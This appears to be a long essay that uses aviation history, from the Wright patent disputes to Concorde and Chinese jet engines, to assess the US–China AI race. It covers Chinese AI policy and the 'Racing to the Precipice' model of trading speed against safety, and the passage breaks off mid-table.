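The United States had fallen far behind in aviation by the time it joined the First World War in 1917. Every American who flew in combat used an aircraft of European design, except for naval crews in flying boats made by Glenn Curtiss. The historian Tom Crouch describes this gap in *Blaming Wilbur and Orville* (2015), which Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers* (2015) quotes at length.

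Crouch blames a lack of money and customers. Between 1908 and 1913 the German government spent $28 million on aviation, more than any other government. France, Russia, Italy and Austria came next, followed by Britain with $3 million. The United States spent $435,000, which put it thirteenth, behind Japan, Chile, Greece and Brazil. Private subscriptions added $3.5 million in Germany and $2.5 million in France. These figures come from a congressional hearing on army aviation, where officers had an interest in showing how far behind they were, and some of the German money went into airships. But the German figure is 64 times the American one, so even large errors would leave the United States far behind Germany.

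The older explanation is that the Wrights spent their time on patent lawsuits. Their 1906 patent covered their method of keeping an aircraft balanced, and in 1909 they sued Curtiss, their main American competitor. According to Time, American aviation suffered immeasurably from the "legal wrangling" between 1909 and 1917. In 1917 the government pressed the patent holders into forming a pool that let manufacturers use all the main patents for a small fee.

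Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* that officials invented the hold-up to get patents cheaply, and they summarise their evidence in Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014). The Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court. The pool cut the royalty on the Wright patent to 1 percent, although in the same year Congress considered 5 percent fair for a patent owned by an enemy. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, also finds that the lawsuits did not discourage production. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims and defends the older account.

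The timing supports Crouch's view. American factories built 49 aircraft in 1914 and 411 in 1916, after European governments began placing war orders but before the patent pool existed. Curtiss's company grew quickly in those years even though he had lost the lawsuit. The comparison with Europe is less conclusive, because a German court had ruled against the Wrights' patent in 1912 and German manufacturers therefore had less to fear from it. Katznelson and Howells also suspect that the pool discouraged later inventions, since patenting fell and sales hardly grew for a decade. A simpler explanation for the weak sales is that the war ended and the army sold its surplus aircraft cheaply.

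Congress had begun to respond in March 1915, when it created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA. NACA's first budget was $5,000, according to Defense Media Network's *From NACA to NASA*. Britain had set up a similar committee in 1909. NACA's first laboratory opened with 11 employees and a wind tunnel that was already obsolete, according to NASA's *The NACA*. In July 1917 Congress voted $640 million for army aviation, well over a thousand times what the government had spent in the five years to 1913. No American-designed fighter reached the front before the war ended 16 months later. American factories mostly built training aircraft and a British bomber.

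The United States neglected aircraft after inventing them, but it now invests far more in AI than China does, which weakens the use of this history as a warning that it could lose its lead in AI. By Crouch's measure, it is in the position Germany held in 1913. The Wrights' problem with secrecy is more relevant, since they could not earn money from their machine without showing it to people who might copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same problem when they sell access to their models and try to hide the models' reasoning. Blériot still had to design, build and learn to fly an aircraft, whereas a company can distil a model by sending it questions.

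### Bombing as a forecast of decisive advantage

Air power had a theory of decisive advantage long before AI did. The Italian officer Giulio Douhet wrote in 1910 that the sky would soon be "a battlefield as important as the land or the sea", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Douhet (1921) developed the idea in *The Command of the Air*, which air forces still reprint.

Douhet argued that defence was difficult because bombers could come from any direction, fighters would struggle to find them in time, and no country could afford guns around every target. He concluded that a country should spend its money on bombers and start "an intense and violent offensive", as quoted in *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet*, even if the enemy bombed it in return. Whichever side destroyed the other's air force would command the air. It could then attack cities with explosives, fire and poison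 gas until the people forced their government to surrender, perhaps before the armies had done much fighting.

Many politicians and planners believed something similar. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive could kill 600,000 people in 60 days. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

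Airminded's *Douhet and the Singularity* (2013) shows how such forecasts went wrong. In 1937 the writer Frank Morison calculated that bombers sighted over Beachy Head, on the south coast, would reach central London within about 13 minutes. Within a few years Beachy Head had a radar station, and radar gave British fighters enough warning to meet the bombers. Neither Morison's book nor Douhet's had allowed for such a defence. Airminded likens these writers to people who expect AI to transform the world beyond recognition, because both extend past trends into a future that they say will be unlike the past.

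The comparison is a fair warning, but it can't prove today's forecasts wrong. Morison was right that bombers would become much faster, and by 1945 they could destroy whole cities. He and Douhet were wrong mainly because they treated the enemy as passive. Defenders can use AI too, as the developers of Firefox did with Mythos Preview. But Britain had five years to develop radar between its first trial in 1935 and the Battle of Britain. If a government can use a new model for hacking within weeks, defenders will need access to something equally good before the attack starts.

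Bombing did not break civilian morale in Britain or Germany, although Allied bombers killed several hundred thousand German civilians. Japan is the best case for Douhet because it surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion of its main islands, but it did so only after a naval blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. A foreword to an American reprint of Douhet's book defends a more modest idea, that command of the air is vital in modern war. The record supports this idea much better than the idea of victory by bombing alone. Hopes for such a victory persist, and Vintage Aviation News' *The Persistent Dream of Victory from the Air* links Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's praise for the American air campaign over Iran to Douhet's ideas.

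The exaggerated forecast made people fear bombing, which was one reason Britain gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in September 1938. It also led some people to conclude that aircraft were too dangerous for separate countries to own. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes proposals for an international air force to keep the peace, many of which relied in practice on the proposer's own armed forces. These plans failed, though more modest international oversight of civil aviation survived.

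### Aircraft production in the Second World War

People who stress industrial strength have a better example in the factories. CNAS's *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023) recalls that at the height of the war the Allies were building over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as Germany, Italy and Japan. For aircraft alone, the ratio over the whole war was about three to one. The following figures are approximate:

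| Country | Aircraft built, 1939–45 | Aircraft built in 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 325,000 | 96,000 |
| Soviet Union | 158,000 | 40,000 |
| Britain | 132,000 | 26,000 |
| Germany | 119,000 | 40,000 |
| Japan | 76,000 | 28,000 |
| Italy | 11,000 | Very few |

The number of aircraft built understates the American advantage, because a four-engined bomber counts the same as a small fighter and the United States built far more heavy bombers than any other country.

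Large factories also became more efficient as they worked. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright, no relation to the brothers, published a rule for how much labour an aircraft took. If A₁ is the labour for the first aircraft, the average for the first *n* is roughly

A₁ × n^(−0.32)

Each time total output doubles, the average cost per aircraft falls by about a fifth. After 1,000 aircraft, it is only about 11 percent of the cost of the first. A country that builds more aircraft therefore learns to build them more cheaply, but this takes time. Ford began work on a huge bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941 and had completed only a few dozen bombers by the end of 1942. In 1944 the factory made about one an hour.

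Germany had the more advanced fighter by then. The Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, was roughly 100 miles an hour faster than the best American fighters. German factories built about 1,400, but many never fought. The engines wore out within a day or so of flying time because Germany lacked the metals to make them durable. Experienced pilots and fuel were also scarce. Germany's synthetic fuel plants produced 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944, but Allied bombing cut their output to 5,000 tons in September.

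AI models resemble aircraft designs, and chips resemble the factories and fuel. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, but each copy needs chips to run. A government with an excellent model and too little compute could be in Germany's position, with a superior machine it can use only on a small scale. This favours the United States, which has far more compute. Chipmakers also improve with experience, much as aircraft makers did, which is one reason SMIC has trouble catching up with TSMC.

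The same history is less encouraging for the United States when AI has to control physical weapons. China has far more robots and factories that it could use for war production. If a long war depended on replacing lost drones, China, rather than the United States, might have the production advantage that America had in 1944. Better AI could make each American drone more effective, but quality does not always make up for numbers, as Germany found with the Messerschmitt 262.

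Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race* suggests that Britain lost its early advantage partly because it failed to dominate aviation and combustion engines. Aviation is a doubtful explanation, because Britain built more aircraft than Germany, had some of the world's best jet engines in 1945, and soon built the first jet airliner.

### The Comet and the Boeing 707

De Havilland's Comet first flew in July 1949 and began carrying paying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before any American jet airliner did. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. To find out why, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked at the corner of an opening.

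De Havilland did not bring a larger, redesigned Comet into service until 1958. That October, it carried the first passengers across the Atlantic by jet, three weeks before Pan Am's first Boeing 707 did the same. But the 707 could carry roughly twice as many people. Boeing built about 1,000 of them, including military versions, while de Havilland built 114 Comets in total.

Boeing gained from being second because the British investigators published what they had learned about metal fatigue, and other companies could learn it without losing an airliner. Boeing also had help from the US government. It had already built jet bombers for the air force, using swept wings based partly on captured German research. It risked $16 million of its own money on a prototype, and the air force then ordered hundreds of tankers developed from it.

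Being early did help once a company had an aircraft that airlines could use profitably. Douglas brought out a similar large jet, the DC-8, about a year after the 707 and sold far fewer. But the Comet arrived before its makers understood the risks, and before anyone could make a jet large enough to cross the Atlantic cheaply.

Chinese AI companies gain from following in much the same way. But the 707 kept its lead for reasons that hardly apply to AI models. Airlines kept their aircraft for decades and trained pilots and mechanics on them, while programmers who use Cursor can switch models in a moment. A developer can also correct many faults in a model within days, whereas de Havilland lost more than four years. An AI company that had a serious accident might therefore recover sooner than de Havilland did, unless the government kept its model off the market.

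### The supersonic airliner race

In November 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the US Federal Aviation Agency, warned President Kennedy that without a rival aircraft the United States could lose 50,000 jobs and billions of dollars. In June 1963 Pan Am took options on Concorde, and a day later Kennedy announced an American project. The Soviet Union also began building a supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144.

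The Tu-144 flew first, on December 31, 1968, two months before Concorde. Boeing planned a larger and faster aircraft than either, but never completed a prototype. Congress stopped funding the project in March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere.

Neither winner of the race to build a supersonic airliner gained much. A Soviet Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people, and the model carried passengers on only 55 flights, in 1977 and 1978. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde. The British and French governments had expected to spend less than £200 million on its development but spent more than £1 billion, most of which they never recovered. Airlines preferred the Boeing 747, which was much slower than Concorde but could carry about four times as many people.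 The 747 first flew three weeks before Concorde, and Boeing sold more than 1,500.

The cancellation hurt Seattle, where Boeing was already laying off workers, but losing this race probably cost the country as a whole less than winning it would have. The officials who warned of disaster had assumed that airlines would pay for speed, but most passengers preferred cheap seats. Jason Furman similarly doubts that customers will pay for ever-better AI models.

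Kratsios takes nearly the opposite lesson from Concorde. In his April 2025 speech, he noted that it had stopped flying more than two decades earlier and that passenger aircraft are now slower than they used to be. He called stagnation "a choice" and named regulation as the chief barrier to supersonic aircraft. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which removed many possible routes. But Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, and only two airlines put it into service, both owned by the governments that had paid for it. Fuel costs were at least as serious a problem as the ban.

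AI has hundreds of millions of users and a very wide range of uses, so it is much less likely than supersonic travel to turn out to be something few people want. Leaving the race might also do more harm. The United States could give up supersonic airliners in 1971 and return to them later without having fallen far behind, because Concorde did not help its makers design a better one. If AI speeds up AI research, a country that stopped for several years might find it much harder to return. The supersonic case does show that a government can badly misjudge how much harm losing a race would do, and that Congress discovered its error only because it was willing to let the other side win.

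### Jet engines and how long a lead can last

China's effort to build a commercial jet engine is the best evidence from aviation that some leads last. *Tech Edge* (Girishankar, 2026), a CSIS report, notes that China still had no certified commercial jet engine in flight in January 2026, even though its government had long made this a priority. China's C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, flies with engines from a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. A state company founded in 2016 to make aircraft engines is developing a replacement. China has done better with fighters, many of which now have Chinese engines.

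The gas inside a modern jet engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of metal and run cooling air through tiny channels inside it. Airlines also need engines that work for thousands of hours without trouble, which military buyers do not always demand. Much of the knowledge needed to build these engines lies in factory methods and decades of records from engines in use, so a rival cannot get it by taking one engine apart.

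Early aircraft technology was much easier to copy. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15. The fighter first flew at the end of 1947 and fought American pilots over Korea three years later. Soviet engineers also copied the American B-29, then the most advanced bomber in the world, after several landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and their copy flew in May 1947. Plans were less useful when the machine was harder to make. French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline's Paris office in 1965 with documents about Concorde, but the Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, was still a poor aircraft.

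AI models are easier to copy than any of these machines, since someone who stole a model's weights could run it without knowing how its developer had trained it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the American lead "largely meaningless" because innovations spread quickly through the industry.

That judgement is reasonable for models but not for chips. Girishankar groups AI and advanced chips together as technologies that depend on deep capital markets and research networks. He puts jet engines in a separate category with lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, because both take decades of cooperation between specialised companies. The American lead in AI therefore rests partly on lithography machines, which are about as hard to copy as jet engines. The most advanced ones come from ASML, a Dutch company.

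Even a lead that lasts for decades may bring only limited power. In May 2025, during a dispute over China's restrictions on rare-earth metals, the US government suspended exports of engines for the C919. It allowed them again in July, after China agreed to ease its restrictions.

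## What China is trying to achieve with AI

Many American officials and companies assume that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* examines this belief through a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic. If the Chinese government has a different aim, it could still be a dangerous rival, but American companies would be racing to AGI mainly against one another.

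### The AI Plus plan

China's State Council published the AI Plus plan on August 26, 2025, as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The name recalls Internet Plus, a Chinese programme from 2015. The State Council wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It hopes AI will help with many ordinary tasks, such as breeding crops, flying farm drones, tutoring schoolchildren, looking after old people and handling bids for public contracts. The plan does not mention AGI or the United States.

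The plan's best-known targets are for what the State Council calls "new generation smart terminal devices" and for intelligent agents (software that carries out tasks for a user). Their "penetration rate" is meant to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan also aims for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" by 2035.

The State Council does not say whether the percentages refer to people, households, companies or new devices sold. A single rate covers both agents and smart terminals, such as cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearable gadgets. The state broadcaster CGTN, in *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), reported the target as adoption of smart terminals and left out agents. If the target measures only smart terminals, China could get much of the way to 70 percent by waiting for people to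 replace their phones. Getting 70 percent of companies to give agents real work would be far harder and would matter more for productivity.

Later plans include targets that are easier to check. In January 2026 the government set a goal of 1,000 industrial agents, 500 uses for them and 1,000 showcase companies by 2027, according to the *Foreign Policy* article that Minval summarised. A manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. These targets still count projects rather than results. The *Foreign Policy* article gives one modest result. A company in Guangdong saves more than $140,000 a year after training a model on images from its cameras to improve quality control, though this kind of work probably doesn't need a frontier model.

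### What the Five-Year Plan adds

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities through 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. His count is in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's translation, endorses AI Plus and promises to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It mentions AGI only briefly, calling for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a passage about agents, robots and other technologies, and sets no date or budget for this. A separate list of brain research includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan uses much stronger language about chips, promising "unconventional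 measures" and "decisive breakthroughs".

Translators disagree about whether the phrase refers to AGI. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence or general-purpose artificial intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose", which describes how many uses a system has rather than how closely it resembles a human mind. But the state news agency Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The state-run *Economic Daily* has also defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is close to what many Americans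 mean by AGI.

The wording therefore cannot show that Chinese planners are indifferent to AGI. Their decision to include it in a five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, released at the same legislative session, is more revealing. Costigan infers that they consider AGI worth exploring but not urgent.

### The case that China wants useful AI

In testimony to a House committee in April, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, schools, research and government offices, and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". On a Brookings podcast two months later, Chan described them as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", internet slang meaning that they believe strongly in AI but not in AGI.

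Reports of discussions among China's leaders fit this view. Xi Jinping held a special Politburo session on AI in 2025, and a DigiChina forum on his message found no mention of AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The expert invited to the session specialized in computer vision, an older branch of the field. Some delegates to the legislature called for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but a year later most considered AGI a distant goal with little bearing on China's economy, according to a ChinaTalk report quoted by AEI. The Wire China finds no sign of a large state investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI.

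Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a lack of chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies have therefore worked hard on models that need less computing power, and many have released their models' weights to win users. The Chinese government might take more interest in AGI if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

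In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that China treats AI as infrastructure and may be years ahead in using it. Their most striking example is Agent Hospital, which Tsinghua University launched in 2024. They write that its virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy. But the project began as a simulation in which AI models played both the patients and the doctors, and the 93 percent was a score on exam questions about respiratory diseases. Klaassen and McDonald add that hospitals in Beijing began using the system in 2025 for admissions, radiology and nursing, and that 260 hospitals across China use DeepSeek. That is under 1 percent of China's more than 38,000 hospitals. These examples are better evidence of what China wants to do with AI than of how much it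 has done.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks China has an advantage that tests of AI models do not measure. Chinese officials have long won promotion by meeting targets for investment and output, and state banks have kept lending to the factories they support. The result is overcapacity, meaning the factories can make more than customers will buy at a profitable price. Economists usually consider this a weakness, but it also makes electric cars, drones and robots cheap, so more people buy them, and companies can use the data from these machines to improve the AI that runs them. More than 60 percent of the electric cars sold in China can now partly drive themselves. The drone maker DJI has cut prices by over 20 percent in its Chinese online shops, and says its machines spray about a third of the country's farmland.

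Overcapacity does not guarantee better AI. Chan notes that many people consider the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology, although China has far more electric cars. Local officials built most of this capacity for reasons unrelated to AI. Zhang's argument therefore explains why China might do well at putting AI into machines, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders also want AGI.

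### The evidence that China wants the frontier too

The American and Chinese governments are more alike than the usual contrast between the two countries suggests, because much of that contrast comes from comparing American companies with the Chinese government. Chorzempa sees "striking similarities" between the Five-Year Plan and the American Action Plan of 2025, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and use, and favour open models. The main difference is that the Chinese government plans to do much more of the work itself.

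Some Chinese companies, like American ones, want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said so publicly, and Alibaba also talks about AGI. In January 2026 Zhipu's founder joined leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent at a Beijing conference called AGI-Next, according to Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation* (2026).

Such talk may not mean much. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and suggests asking what people mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China" before deciding whether China takes AGI seriously. People at a single Chinese company may not even agree on a definition, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. But founders' stated aims deserve some weight, because founders have a lot of influence over what their researchers work on, and AGI built by DeepSeek would matter even if the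 Politburo had not asked for it.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view to Chan's. It argues that Chinese leaders want frontier breakthroughs so that they have general intelligence under their own control, and also want AI used throughout the economy to keep public support and make money. It describes the two aims as "mutually reinforcing, not competing", and notes that Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programmes since 2020. It is right that a country can pursue both aims, but it goes too far in claiming that AI Plus contains targets linked to AGI, because the targets for 2027 and 2030 concern devices and agents.

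It can also be hard to tell efforts to put AI to use from efforts to build AGI. CSET describes a project in Wuhan to test "embodied" AI, in which agents learn by acting in a real environment. AI scientists in Beijing had proposed this method by 2021 as an alternative route to AGI, though from outside the project looks like an ordinary attempt to put AI to use. There are plans to extend it to the whole country.

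Spreading AI also requires good models. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps and any mistake ruins the job. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will finish about 61 percent of its jobs. At 97 percent, it will finish only about 22 percent. A small difference in quality can therefore decide whether a company can trust an agent with long tasks. This is one reason the State Council included stronger models, AI chips and very large computing clusters in the AI Plus plan. But a model a few months behind the best may be good enough for most of this work, so the plan gives China a strong reason to stay close to the United States but much less reason to overtake it.

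Armies have more reason to care about being ahead, because their drones must be able to beat the enemy's. This is plainly a competition, although it does not require AGI. The Chinese government promises in the Five-Year Plan to develop "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" faster and to give the military easier access to advanced civilian technology. Chinese strategists call the wider change "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, command and planning. Janes, a defence publisher, considers it a military priority of the plan.

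China's spending on chips is the strongest evidence of urgency. Chan compares it with the Manhattan Project, but he does not say the same of China's work on AGI. Chinese designers supplied nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold in the country in 2025; before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of the market. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. According to a Reuters report that Chan cites, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, though a commercial version is probably years away. But China would need these chips whether it wanted to train AGI or to run cheaper models in a million factories, so the spending is better evidence that its leaders want to stop depending on the United States than of what they want the chips for.

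### What public documents can show

Companies and local officials act on China's plans, so the plans are more than propaganda. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. If leaders publicly asked for factory robots but wanted AGI, much of the country would be working on the wrong thing.

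Plans are a less reliable guide to secret projects and to the future. The American government did not announce the Manhattan Project, and DigiChina's forum on the Politburo session described it as only "one brief glimpse" of the party's thinking. Geopolitechs warns, however, that official silence leads people to imagine a hidden programme. A secret attempt to build AGI at the frontier would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and Chinese companies would probably notice the shortage. Plans also go out of date. The 2021 plan barely mentioned AI, and ChatGPT appeared the next year.

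The published evidence supports Chan on the government's present priorities. Chinese leaders mainly want to use AI and to make their own chips, and they allow companies and scientists to pursue AGI as one possibility among several. Nobody has shown that beating the United States to AGI is their overriding goal. This is a good reason to doubt that the two governments are racing to AGI, but not to dismiss worries about Chinese drones or hacking, which depend on what Chinese models can do.

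### How Chinese officials answer talk of a race

Chinese officials usually reject the language of a race when they address foreigners. In the AI Plus plan, the State Council calls AI an "international public good" and supports a leading role for the United Nations in governing it. At home they sound more competitive. In the Five-Year Plan they promise to gain the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and Chorzempa notes military metaphors about storming fortified positions. R. David Edelman, the former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that both countries exploit the idea of a race, but it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

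In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted China to cooperate, but he also wanted the United States to keep limiting chip sales there. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". That same month, China's commerce ministry dismissed American charges of distillation as groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

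These answers were mostly about American restrictions, not the dangers of AI. China's minister of state security had himself recently called for faster work on a system to manage the risks of AI. At the White House on September 24, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that, as Beijing sees it, the United States wants help with the safety of frontier AI while denying China the chips to build it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, likewise found that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the top complaint.

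If the Chinese government greatly feared AI, it could slow its own companies without waiting for other countries. Richard Hanania, an American commentator, asks why it has not done so, given how readily it censors video games to protect public morals. Its leaders may think the benefits outweigh the risks, or they may not want to fall further behind, in which case the race already affects their decisions.

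### Whether the race could become real

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Something like this has already happened with chips, where American officials who feared a race helped to speed one up. China had ambitious plans for the industry by 2014, but Chan argues that American restrictions after 2018 "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, compares the two latest Five-Year Plans. The earlier one, which the government drafted before the broad controls of October 2022, treated chips and AI largely as part of modernising the economy. Security matters much more in the new one.

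The same could happen with AGI. Chinese leaders hear American officials say that whoever wins AI wins, and they see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. They might conclude that the Americans are right, or that it is too risky to assume they are wrong. Progress in AI could also persuade them, and a model that found dangerous flaws in Chinese software would be more convincing than statements by American officials.

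Even if China's government believed it was in a race to AGI, it would still have far fewer chips than the United States, and might decide to bargain, spy or sabotage instead of trying to build AGI first. Its choice of words is also weak evidence of its aims. In September Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Trump wanted the name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

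The government's use of China's chips would be a better sign of whether it is racing for AGI. If it ordered companies to pool them to train one enormous model, it would probably have decided to race. At present it is building a national network that sends computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. Such a network suits thousands of separate users much better than a single huge training run.

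## How racing affects safety, and whether rivals can slow down together

Developers make an AI model safer by testing it for dangerous abilities, working out what goals it picked up in training and holding it back until they have corrected its faults. This takes time, which a rival can use to catch up, so a race gives every developer a reason to skip some of the work. The pressure depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the rivals fear each other and whether they can check each other's promises.

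### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 to describe how one state's defensive steps alarm other states into responding. They can all end up poorer and no safer, even if none of them wants a war.

In 1978 another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained that the problem is severe when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve both purposes. It is mild when neither is true. A fortress on a border, for example, threatens nobody because it cannot move.

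AI makes it hard to tell defence from attack. Claude Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix security flaws in their browser, but an attacker could use the same ability to break into it. A government cannot tell from satellite photographs of a foreign data centre whether the chips inside are being used to design drugs or weapons. Nobody yet knows whether AI will make attacking easier than defending.

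Governments may also misjudge who is stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

### A model of the trade between speed and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in "Racing to the Precipice", which they circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that all goes well equals the winner's safety level. If things go wrong, the disaster hurts every team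 equally.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

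s − D > s(1 − e), which means s > D/e

The leader does best to choose the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower:

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by choosing a level of 0.2, and that win would be worth 0.2 to it. The leader's victory is worth the same to the follower (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so the follower gains nothing by taking the risk.

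| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Both sides of the debate can use these numbers. Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent, which supports the case for export controls. Doubling the enmity raises it to 80 percent, which supports the case for less hostile language. A policy that doubled both would leave the risk at 60 percent, and chip controls may well increase both.

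Only the follower's enmity toward the leader matters in this calculation. If the United States is ahead, the safety of its AI therefore depends partly on how much the Chinese government would mind an American victory. When American officials promise dominance, they give China more reason to take risks, which leaves American developers less time to be careful.

The model measures a lead as a fraction of the delay that full safety would require, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that delay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. If full safety took that long, an American lead of seven to nine months would be about 0.3 to 0.75. With enmity of 1, the probability of disaster would be between 25 and 70 percent. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it suggests that the present lead is long enough for some useful safety work,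 though too short for full safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. So can giving teams more information about each other's capabilities, because they then take more risks. This complicates arms control, which usually relies on openness. However, the information in the model is about how close the race is. Proof that a rival is keeping to a safety standard should lead teams to take fewer risks.

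The model has a finish line, which the real competition may not have, and it leaves out customers, who may avoid a company whose AI systems misbehave. It also assumes that both teams know how dangerous the technology is and that the leader wants to use its lead to improve safety. A government that saw little danger would not use even a long lead that way.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals can agree to slow down depends on which of two games they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is better off racing no matter what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

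The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will.

The difference comes from how attractive it is to race alone. In the example below, each number is what an outcome is worth to a country, and *r* is the probability that racing to victory ends in disaster.

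| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
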